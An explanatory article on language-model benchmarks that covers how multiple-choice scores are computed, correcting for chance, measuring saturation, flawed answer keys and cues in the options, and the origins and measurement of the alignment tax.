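# Benchmark saturation, multiple-choice training and the alignment tax in language models

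## What are saturation, multiple-choice testing and the alignment tax?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Researchers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice, meaning the model answers each question by choosing from a few listed options, usually by letter. As models improve, a benchmark can reach saturation, where the best models score so close to the maximum that researchers can't reliably tell them apart by their scores.

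A language model may lose some of its ability when developers train it to follow instructions and behave safely. People who work on AI safety call this loss, along with any other drawback of making a model behave well, the alignment tax. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, notes that researchers use the term informally and measure the tax as a benchmark score before alignment training minus the score after it. Anything that distorts the scores can therefore distort the measured tax.

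### How developers make a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce whole sentences.

Pre-training, the first stage of training, adjusts the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, until the model predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. This text usually includes all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and numerous websites, according to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but only continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions.

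Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, people write demonstrations of good replies and the model trains to reproduce them. This is usually called instruction tuning when the demonstrations show requests and how to carry them out. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that demonstrations vary in quality and convey finer human preferences poorly.

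Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is meant to fill that gap. People compare several replies to the same request and mark which they prefer. These judgements are used to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts how much people would like a reply. The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Safety tuning can use the same methods to teach the model to refuse harmful requests or answer them carefully. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the field has since expanded from this method to a broader set of post-training techniques.

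### MMLU, the standard multiple-choice benchmark

Hendrycks and colleagues built the Massive Multitask Language Understanding benchmark (MMLU) because models had so quickly outscored people on earlier benchmarks. The top models beat the human score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, in less than a year, and on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, in about a year. Yet the same models were clearly much worse than people at understanding language overall.

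MMLU has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected them from free online sources, including practice questions for the United States medical licensing examination. Every question has four options. The format was a practical choice because multiple-choice answers are easy to score, whereas free text is hard to mark and has no standard measure.

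MMLU was hard in 2020. The three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 25%, the same as blind guessing, and the largest scored 43.9%. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, based partly on the results of top exam candidates and partly on educated guesses. They expected MMLU to last. But in 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, replaced the tests on its public leaderboard with new ones that included MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. According to Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*, it did so because models were "getting too good".

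The original is still in use. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark and analyses the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 of its questions.

### One question scored in three ways

"The model got 60% on MMLU" sounds like a complete statement. It isn't, because there are several ways to decide which option a model has picked. Take an invented question:

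> What is the main cause of ocean tides?
> A. Wind
> B. The Moon's gravity
> C. Earth's magnetic field
> D. Undersea earthquakes

**Probability of the letter.** This is the original MMLU method. The prompt contains up to five solved examples, then the question with its options, then the word "Answer:". The software compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the highest as the model's answer. If they are 0.30, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, the model's answer is B, and it gets the point if B is correct. The method ignores all other tokens, which share the remaining 0.15, so a model can earn the point even when the token it would have written is none of the four letters.

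The opposite error also happens. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C". The first token is "A", so the software records A. On the tides question, the software would record option A, "Wind", for a model about to write "A common explanation is the Moon's gravity".

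**Cloze scoring** uses a prompt that contains the question but not the options. The software puts each option's text after "Answer:" in turn and computes the probability the model assigns to it. Long answers are at a disadvantage because each extra token multiplies the total by another probability below one. Suppose "Wind" gets 0.02 and "The Moon's gravity" gets 0.01. Raw probability makes wind the model's answer. A common remedy is to divide the logarithm of the probability by the number of characters, which gives −3.91/4 = −0.98 for wind and −4.61/18 = −0.26 for the Moon's gravity. The second number is higher, so the same model is now marked right (assuming the other two options score lower). Cloze scoring also cannot properly handle an option like "none of the above".

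**Extraction from a written answer.** The model writes a reply, perhaps with some reasoning, and a program searches it for the choice. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) uses typical rules. The program looks for a phrase such as "The answer is (A)", then for the first isolated letter in the final sentence, and marks the reply wrong if it finds neither. In a manual check of 200 replies, the extraction was correct 98.5% of the time. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) shows a failure in which one rule picked up an answer from the model's preliminary reasoning and missed the final answer because its formatting did not fit the pattern.

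Written answers have become more common partly because some companies do not reveal token probabilities to outside users. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gives this as the reason that HELM, CRFM's evaluation suite, switched to reading the letter the model writes.

These choices change scores substantially. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three scoring programs using the same models and the same MMLU questions. LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta, scored 63.6% by letter probability and 63.7% when it had to write the letter, but only 48.8% under a hybrid method that displayed the options and compared the probabilities of the full answers, letter and text together. Under the hybrid method it scored below Falcon-40B, which it beat comfortably under the other two.

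No one scoring method suits every model. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared letter and cloze scoring on 15 base models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the eight weakest models scored near chance by letter but above it by cloze. The strongest, Llama3-70B, got 93.7% by letter and 69.0% by cloze. The paper also tracked OLMo-7B-0424 during pre-training. Its letter score on MMLU stayed at chance (25%) until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its cloze score was already well above chance. The model had some of the knowledge before it could handle the letter format, and the letter score alone would not have shown this.

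### Correcting for chance

A score of 40% means one thing when there are four options and another when there are two. The usual correction, for questions with *k* options, is

corrected score = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Corrected for guessing, a score of 40% on four-option questions becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20. The same score on two-option questions becomes −0.20, which is worse than random guessing. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, which has four options per question, so its corrected score is about 0.25.

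The formula assumes that a model knows the answer to a share *p* of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. Its accuracy is then *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*, and solving for *p* gives the corrected score. Exam boards know the same rule in another form, which gives one point for each right answer and deducts 1/(*k* − 1) for each wrong one. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, uses this form. With four options, 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones give 40 − 60/3 = 20 points.

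Benchmarks that mix question types need some correction for guessing. *MuseBench* (2026), on understanding audiovisual art, applies it question by question because the number of options varies. *FactoryBench* (2026), on industrial machines, explains that a score of 0.5 is no better than chance in a format where guessing would score 0.5, but is above chance where guessing would score 0.25.

Treating a model as either knowing the answer or guessing blindly is crude, because a model can rule out two options and guess among the rest. The correction also doesn't solve the format problem. It would put OLMo's early letter scores near zero, as if the model knew nothing.

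### Where the phrase "alignment tax" comes from

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the phrase. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that a careful project to build an aligned advanced AI would take at least 50% longer than a project that cut every corner, or two years longer, whichever was less. Yudkowsky drew comparisons with engineering, saying that most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. The page is now on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. Its argument is about time and doesn't use the word "tax".

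Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and says he credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano posted slides from a 2019 talk as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), and in a comment on that post the researcher Rohin Shah described the tax as "extra technical cost for safety". Christiano was interested in how to deal with the tax, and EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises two approaches, which are getting developers to accept it, through persuasion or coordination, and doing research to reduce it.

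None of this involved a test score until Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their main intervention was a prompt, with no extra training. They placed fourteen invented conversations, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate, before the user's request, and ran tests with and without them. On two sets of programming problems, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse and the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, noticeably better. On Lambada, a language-modelling test, it lowered scores slightly at every size. They warned that stronger interventions than a prompt might still reduce performance. They also found that changes in Lambada's formatting moved the scores much more than the prompt did, which is a reason for caution about any small tax.

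Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, split the concept up in 2022. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates:

- performance taxes, where the aligned model does worse at some task than the unaligned one;
- development taxes, meaning the researchers' time, the computing power and the pay of the people who give feedback;
- time-to-deployment taxes, the delay between having a pre-trained model and having one aligned enough to release.

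Leike put rough numbers on the last two. Developing InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following version of GPT-3, cost perhaps 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3 itself. The alignment steps took about nine months that first time, and later about three. A performance tax can also be negative, since alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores. (Leike's split has a near relative in AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness*, which judges alignment proposals by performance, cost and date.)

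Writers still confuse these senses. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that RLHF has made leading models more capable as well as better behaved, so the tax is negative. A commenter replied that this covers only one meaning, the effect of alignment work on how useful AI is. That tax could be negative even if a safe transformative AI were still harder to build than a dangerous one, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. Benchmark experiments provide evidence about Leike's performance tax but very little about the other senses. "Safety tax" is also used loosely. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* gives it as a synonym, but in experiments it tends to mean specifically the accuracy a model loses through safety tuning.

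### Three claims that need different evidence

It is easy to slide from "benchmark scores are unreliable" to "training for benchmarks harms models" to "alignment harms models". These are separate claims.

A model's benchmark score can rise without an improvement in the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. To show this, a researcher needs a second measure of the same ability that stays flat while the benchmark score rises. OLMo's letter score is a mild case, since part of its rise came from learning how to answer with a letter.

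Training a model on the multiple-choice format can reduce its ability. Evidence of this loss has to come from comparing the model's performance on other kinds of task, such as questions it must answer in its own words, before and after the training, because an inflated score doesn't show that ability has fallen.

The alignment tax is the loss of ability that alignment training can cause. It is measured by comparing one model's performance before and after instruction or safety tuning, on tasks the tuning was not supposed to affect.

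Any of these can be true without the others. A developer might train a model on test-like questions, raise its MMLU score by ten points and change nothing else. The same training might instead teach the model real chemistry but make its essays worse. And safety tuning without any multiple-choice questions could still make the model somewhat worse at arithmetic.

Researchers can still confuse them in a single experiment. Suppose instruction tuning teaches a model to begin its replies with "I believe the answer is". Letter scoring checks only the first token, so the score may drop, and the drop will look like an alignment tax even if the model goes on to write the correct letter every time.

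## When is a benchmark saturated?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated only if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores bunch together well below that ceiling, at 60% rather than 99% for example, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated.

A benchmark can become useful again after scores stagnate. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in their slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give the example of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which models had similar scores until a new kind of model scored clearly higher. Faulty tests can also cause a plateau, as they did on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where some tests rejected correct solutions.

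A benchmark isn't necessarily saturated when models pass human level, because it can still distinguish between them. Two models scoring 90% and 93% on MMLU would both beat MMLU's estimated expert score of 89.8%, but the second would still be clearly better at the test. Human scores are also often missing or measured inconsistently.

### How the saturation index works

Akhtar and colleagues turn their definition into a number between 0 and 1, based on the five best scores on a benchmark's public leaderboard. They compare the gap between the first and fifth scores with the error expected from a test of limited length.

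Suppose a model answers a fraction *s* of *n* questions correctly. Its standard error, roughly how far the score would typically move if the test used a fresh set of similar questions, is

SE(*s*) = √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

The index replaces *n* with a smaller "effective" number of questions, *n*_eff = *n*^α, where α is between 0 and 1. By default α is 0.5, so *n*_eff is the square root of *n*. Benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and Akhtar and colleagues wanted to keep the largest ones from looking unsaturated just because their size gives them tiny statistical errors.

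The standard error of the gap between the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best *s*₅ is then

SE_gap = √( (*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *n*_eff )

Dividing the gap by this error gives *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE_gap, and the saturation index is *S* = exp(−*R*²). If the top five models are tied, *S* is 1. It drops to 0.37 when the gap is one standard error and to 0.02 when the gap is two. The paper calls saturation very low when *S* is below 0.01, low up to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7, high up to 0.9 and very high above that.

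MMLU makes a convenient example. Its test portion has 14,042 questions (the rest of the 15,908 are for worked examples and tuning). Suppose the best model scores 92.0% and the fifth 90.5%:

- *n*_eff = √14,042 ≈ 118.5
- SE_gap = √((0.92 × 0.08 + 0.905 × 0.095) / 118.5) ≈ 0.0367
- *R* = 0.015 / 0.0367 ≈ 0.41
- *S* = exp(−0.41²) ≈ 0.85

So saturation is high. But the answer depends heavily on α:

| α | Effective questions | Standard error of the gap | *R* | *S* | Saturation |
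|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 39.9 points | 0.04 | 0.999 | very high |
| 0.5 | 118.5 | 3.7 points | 0.41 | 0.85 | high |
| 1 | 14,042 | 0.34 points | 4.4 | practically 0 | very low |

Setting α to 1 gives the textbook calculation, in which a gap of 1.5 points is more than four standard errors and the first model is clearly ahead. With α at 0.5, the gap would have to exceed about 7 points to pass the usual 95% test.

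There is a decent argument for assuming more error than the textbook formula gives, because scores also vary with the prompt and the scoring method, sometimes by far more than 1.5 points. But that kind of error doesn't shrink as a test gets longer, whereas the index's error does (with the fourth root of *n*, when α is 0.5). The square root is a compromise between ignoring test size and letting it dominate, and nobody derived it from measurements of the noise.

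Akhtar and colleagues checked how much these choices matter. When they changed α from 0.5 to 1, only 18.3% of their benchmarks (11 of 60) stayed in the same category. When they changed it to 0, 23.3% did, and when they used the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% did. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. They report that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring category, though the MMLU example moves three. The index is therefore reasonable evidence that one benchmark is more saturated than another, but weak evidence of how many benchmarks are saturated.

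Another weakness of the index is that *S* measures how tightly the top scores bunch together, not how close they are to the highest possible score. It uses the best score so far as a stand-in for that maximum. LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers regularly refresh its questions, gets *S* = 0.99 even though its best models scored only about 79%. The paper acknowledges that this is stagnation by its own definition.

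### What the study found across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, drawn mainly from developers' reports and highly cited papers. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, with 14 rated very high. The top scores on nearly half of the benchmarks were therefore tightly bunched, but given the problem with the ceiling, some of those benchmarks had merely stagnated.

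The figure also reflects only the scores available at the time of the study. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best score in the study was 87.7%. By August 2026, the best score had risen to 94.1%, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026).

Among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The average index was 0.51 for the newest group, 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for the oldest, but the trend was not statistically significant. The paper still names age as one of the two most consistent predictors, because age still predicted saturation in a regression that considered many properties at once. It suggests that developers keep optimising against the same fixed target. That may be right, but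 older tests were also written to challenge weaker models, which would produce the same pattern without anyone optimising for them.

The other consistent predictor was the number of questions, with larger tests less saturated. The formula for *S* itself produces part of this effect. If the top scores stay at 92.0% and 90.5%, *S* is 0.97 with 500 questions and 0.64 with 100,000, a drop from very high to moderate saturation. Longer tests do detect smaller differences, so the advice to build them is sound, but the regression isn't independent evidence for it.

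The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between its 28 closed-ended benchmarks, such as multiple-choice tests, and its 31 open-ended ones. The two groups were similar in age, so this is one of the study's fairer comparisons, and it is evidence against blaming the multiple-choice format for saturation. However, the open-ended category is broad. It includes MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, because the model writes out its answer, even though each problem has one answer that a program can check. The top five scores on MATH-500 ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%.

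Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference either, and the paper therefore rejects the idea that private tests last longer. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the saturated share of them could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The study could have missed a large benefit.

Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts were somewhat more durable than others of similar age.

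The subject of a test may matter more than its format. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) compared the same index with the best score on each benchmark. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, yet all but one were highly saturated. QuAC and Natural Questions, whose questions can be ambiguous, were also highly saturated.

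Majumdar attributes the stagnation to a built-in limit in some tasks. If the "right" piece of writing depends on a reader's taste, and the prompt doesn't reveal that taste, no model can reliably produce it. On this view, scores on some stagnated benchmarks are already at their true ceiling, and a better model won't raise them. The scores alone aren't enough to confirm this, because unreliable judges or a weakness shared by current models could produce the same pattern.

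### How wrong answer keys lower the ceiling

A test can also have a ceiling below 100% because some of its listed answers are wrong. Even a model that knows every correct answer will lose points on those questions.

The most thorough audit of MMLU is Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*. Fourteen experts checked 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects, looking up the original source where they could. After adjusting for the size of each subject, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of the questions are flawed:

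| Problem | Share of MMLU |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% |
| Several correct options | 1.54% |
| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42% |
| No correct option | 0.62% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% |

Some benchmark questions are flawed. Software that copied a chemistry question from its source turned part of the question into option A, so the last option was lost. The answer key for a logic question marks a formula correct with a pair of brackets and wrong without them, although the brackets don't change its meaning.

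These figures give a rough ceiling for MMLU. A perfect model that missed every flawed question would score 93.5%. If it lost points only where the answer key is wrong, it would score 98.6%. The real ceiling is between the two, because a model facing two correct options will pick the listed one about half the time. The 92.0% in the earlier example is therefore between 1.5 and 6.6 points below the ceiling, rather than 8.

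The number of flawed questions also varies widely by subject. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were flawed, and 33 had the wrong answer in the key. High-school mathematics had one flawed question. Gema and colleagues report that rankings changed when they removed the flawed questions, with one version of Llama 3.1 going from 16th to joint first in virology. But only 43 virology questions remained, so a single question separates a score of 0.93 (joint first) from 0.91 (fifth). The audit is strong evidence that the virology scores are unreliable, but weaker evidence that the new ranking is better.

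They also noticed that in professional law and formal logic, some models did as well or better on flawed questions as on sound ones, and suggested that the models had memorised the answers. The models may instead have matched the answer key through knowledge and luck, because most of the flawed questions in both subjects (11 of 18 in law and 9 of 13 in logic) have several correct options.

Manual audits are slow, which has led researchers to look for bad questions in the pattern of models' answers. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, did this with 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Item response theory is a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the properties of each question together. In their version, the probability that a model's answer matches the key is

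*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) · σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The floor *c* allows for guessing, and the ceiling *d* is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model would match the answer key on that question.

For a sound question, *d* should be close to 1, however hard the question is. If the key is wrong, stronger models match it less often than weaker ones. Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0, and flagged it if the second version fitted better. Of the 874 questions they flagged, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% were mislabelled. GPT-5.4, another language model, made these judgements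 using assessments from several strong models. The method looks for questions where strong models disagree with the key, so it will naturally score well when strong models are also the judges, and these figures probably need human spot checks. The method can also confuse questions that have a wrong key with questions that are too hard for every current model.

Moving to a new benchmark doesn't automatically raise the score ceiling, because errors can carry over from older benchmarks. Gema and colleagues found MMLU's mistakes in MMLU-Pro, and Land and Bikel found MMLU-Pro's mistakes in newer benchmarks that reuse its questions.

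Not every flaw in a benchmark lowers the highest score a model can achieve, because a badly written question can still have the right answer in its key. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit that uses language models to inspect multiple-choice questions, flagged 84% of the MMLU questions it checked for at least one problem. Most of the problems were breaches of good question-writing practice (64% of questions had two or more) or signs that models may have seen the question in training (45%). The badly written questions were harder for models and the possibly leaked ones were easier, so the two problems push scores in opposite directions.

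By August 2026 the four leading models in Agarwal and Jain's survey came with no published MMLU score. The omission doesn't prove saturation, since developers can leave out a result for many reasons, but it does mean that nobody can calculate the index for those models. The survey also shows how little room MMLU has left. Sarvam-105B, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, scored 90.6%, which is only 3 to 8 points below the estimated ceiling. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions, it scored 11.2% against 64.7% for the best model surveyed. MMLU could never show a difference of that size between them. (A ceiling can hide losses in the same way, which matters for measuring the alignment tax.)

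### When saturation means that a task is mastered

Saturation can be good news. If a benchmark fairly tests an ability and the best models all score close to its true ceiling, they may have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues accept this, and contrast it with cases where a test is too short or too narrow to reveal remaining differences between models.

Developers often assume a model has mastered a benchmark once it scores about 95%, and blame the remaining errors on bad questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues tested that assumption on fifteen older benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025). They gave the questions to several leading models, inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, and corrected or removed the bad ones. This method misses any bad question on which every model's answer matches the answer key.

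The share of model errors caused by bad questions varies widely between benchmarks. On SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic problems, cleaning up the questions cut the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3. On GSM8K, which has longer school mathematics problems, the average fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the errors were the models' own. In MMLU's high-school mathematics, bad questions caused only 5% of the errors.

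Some of the real mistakes were basic. One question describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea because "it" got full of ink, and asks what "it" refers to. Most of the models chose the pen instead of the coffee. Other mistakes were systematic. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. These models date from January 2025 or earlier, and current ones may not make the same mistakes. Even so, a score of 95% looks the same whether the missing 5% comes from bad questions or from a consistent weakness in the model.

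Results on the high-school mathematics questions are an example of good evidence of mastery. Two separate audits found very few bad questions, and they agreed on 99 of the 100 questions they both checked. OpenAI's o1, at its highest reasoning setting, made one error on the 268 cleaned questions. That score is hard to explain unless o1 is good at these questions or had seen them before.

Rewording the questions helps separate those two explanations, since a memorised answer is less likely to survive a change of wording. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, found that models answer reworded questions more consistently on tasks where they score higher, and argue that consistency comes with mastery. *Brittlebench* (2026), however, reports that changes that preserve a question's meaning can lower scores on widely used benchmarks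 by up to about 21%.

The two findings are compatible, since a drop of "up to" 21% is the worst case and a strong correlation across many tasks leaves room for exceptions. Because of those exceptions, a high score isn't enough to assume consistency on a particular benchmark. Testing for it requires rewording that benchmark's questions and checking whether the score drops.

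## What does a multiple-choice score measure?

A model can pick the right option without being able to give the answer unaided. For example, if the question is "Which number solves *x*³ − 6*x* = 40?" and the options are 2, 3, 4 and 5, solving the equation from scratch takes some algebra, but a model that sees the options can try each one and find that 4³ − 6 × 4 = 40. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) call this way of working backwards "plug-and-chug" in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*.

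Elimination also helps. A model that rules out 2 and 3 as too small will be right half the time if it guesses between the other two. Some options give cues that have little to do with the subject, for example by being the odd one out. And a model with no basis for choosing may tend to pick a particular letter or position.

### Answering without seeing the question

Hiding the question directly tests whether the options contain cues to the answer. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short description. If the options held no useful information, the models should have done no better than always choosing the most common letter in the answer key. They did significantly better in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.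 The largest gain was 33 points, for Llama 2 70B, which scored 58.5% on HellaSwag.

To find the reason, Balepur and colleagues tested for memorisation by showing models the question with four blank options, or with the correct answer repeated four times, so that only a model that had memorised the letter could do well. Scores stayed close to the baseline, which makes memorised letters unlikely, though a model could still recognise the text of an answer it had seen before. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse when given each option separately than when given all four together, so they were probably comparing the options.

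Models could sometimes work out the missing question from the answer options. Given "a glass bottle", "a metal can", "a plastic bottle" and "an apple core", Mixtral guessed that the question was which item is most likely to be biodegradable. The real question was which would decay fastest. A model that earns the point this way knows something about decay.

Newer models can also beat chance without seeing the questions. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the test with 12 models, and all of them did so. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC. They also read samples of the models' written reasoning. When a model guessed at the question and then chose correctly, its guess matched the real ARC question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly.

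Other successes were much less impressive. One question asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, with the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, Gemini wrongly switched to the glass bottle. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so the percentages are rough, but they are a good reason not to treat every options-only success as cheating. *BenchMarker* counts such a success as a flaw only if the question the models infer differs from the real one.

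Some cues are too subtle for a model to use without practice. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find the correct option from the options alone, then tested it on new questions. The last column here applies the usual correction for guessing:

| Benchmark | Chance | Score without the question | Corrected score |
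|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 0.83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |

Two of these benchmarks were meant to fix earlier ones. MMLU-Pro has ten options instead of four, which makes a blind guess less likely to be right, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options, and they were easier for the trained model to spot. *BenchMarker* also found that some of them were implausible and others were correct. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag selected to have fewer cues, but it came out worse than the original.

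These scores measure how much information the options contain, and an ordinary model may use much less of it. Before the extra training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that is also given the question may not use the cues in the options at all.

### Preferences for letters and positions

A preference for one letter doesn't raise a score by itself. If the correct answers are spread evenly over A, B, C and D, a model that chooses A whenever it is unsure will be right a quarter of the time, the same as if it guessed at random. The preference matters when the answer key is uneven, or when the preference is strong enough to override partial knowledge. In both cases the score depends on the order of the options.

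This seems to be a small problem for at least one recent model. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on six benchmarks of questions about videos. Shuffling the options or labelling them with digits changed its score by at most 1.3 points on any benchmark. When they showed it the video but neither the question nor the options, the letters it chose were right about as often as chance. The shuffling and relabelling results are better evidence about the total score than about any one question, because individual answers can change in both directions and leave the average the same.

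### The same questions with and without options

To find out how much the options help, researchers need to ask the same questions without them and mark the written answers. Chandak and colleagues do this with answer matching. The model sees only the question and writes an answer. A second language model receives the question, that answer and, as a reference, the correct option from the original test, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. This is usually easier than judging an answer without a reference, because the second model doesn't have to solve the problem.

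They first tried it on hard competition problems from the MATH benchmark, where a program can check the final answer. Qwen2.5-7B solved about 52% of them. To see how well each marking method agreed with the program, problem by problem, they used a statistic called Scott's π:

π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

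| Method | π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 0.97 |
| Judging by DeepSeek-V3 without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Asking whether each option is correct, one at a time | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

Lucky guesses alone can't explain the low π for multiple choice. If the model had guessed blindly among four options on the 48% of problems it couldn't solve, it would have gained 12 points. Multiple choice and the program would then have agreed on 88% of problems, compared with 51% expected by chance, and π would have been about 0.75. Help from the options probably caused most of the extra disagreement, since 85% of the errors were problems that multiple choice marked right and the program marked wrong.

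Asking about one option at a time produced an overall score of about 50%, which is nearly correct, but often gave the model credit for the wrong problems. An accurate overall score can therefore be a poor guide to what a model can do.

For MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, people graded the written answers, and the better answer-matching models agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Without the options, scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20%, and the best model tested got 60%. So a benchmark that looks close to saturated in one format may still leave plenty of room for improvement in another.

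That comparison covers only part of each benchmark. More than half of the questions were removed because they made no sense without the options or had several right answers, and those that remained were disproportionately about science and mathematics. The human markers also relied on the reference answers, so they and the matching model could agree even when the answer key was wrong.

A lower score without options doesn't always mean that the model knows less than its multiple-choice score suggested. In the study by Piercy and colleagues, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 80.6% with options on EgoSchema, a set of questions about first-person videos. Two judge models accepted only 22.6% and 30.2% of its open-ended answers. But when another model, which could not see the video, matched those same answers to the nearest option, 73.9% matched the correct one. Much of the gap on EgoSchema seems to come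 from the judges' standard for precision. On another benchmark, Video-MME v2, matching raised the score only to 49.3%, far below the 68.2% with options.

The study also found that some of the multiple-choice score did not depend on the videos. Without them, Gemini kept about half of its accuracy on average, and 29% of its margin over chance.

### What an AUC of 0.65 means

Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,080 questions about long recordings for *LongAudioSpan* and asked each one in two forms, with four options and open-ended. Judge models marked the open-ended answers from 0 to 1 against a checklist. The researchers then used AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a correct choice predicts a good open-ended answer.

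AUC is the probability that a model's open-ended mark is higher on a random question it got right in multiple choice than on a random question it got wrong, with a tie counting as half. Suppose the open-ended marks are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three questions the model got right, and 0.5 and 0.3 on two it got wrong. Of the six possible pairs, the question it got right has the higher mark in four and one is a tie, so AUC is 4.5/6 = 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that the multiple-choice result did not help predict the open-ended mark, and 1 would mean that every question the model got right had a higher mark than every question it got wrong.

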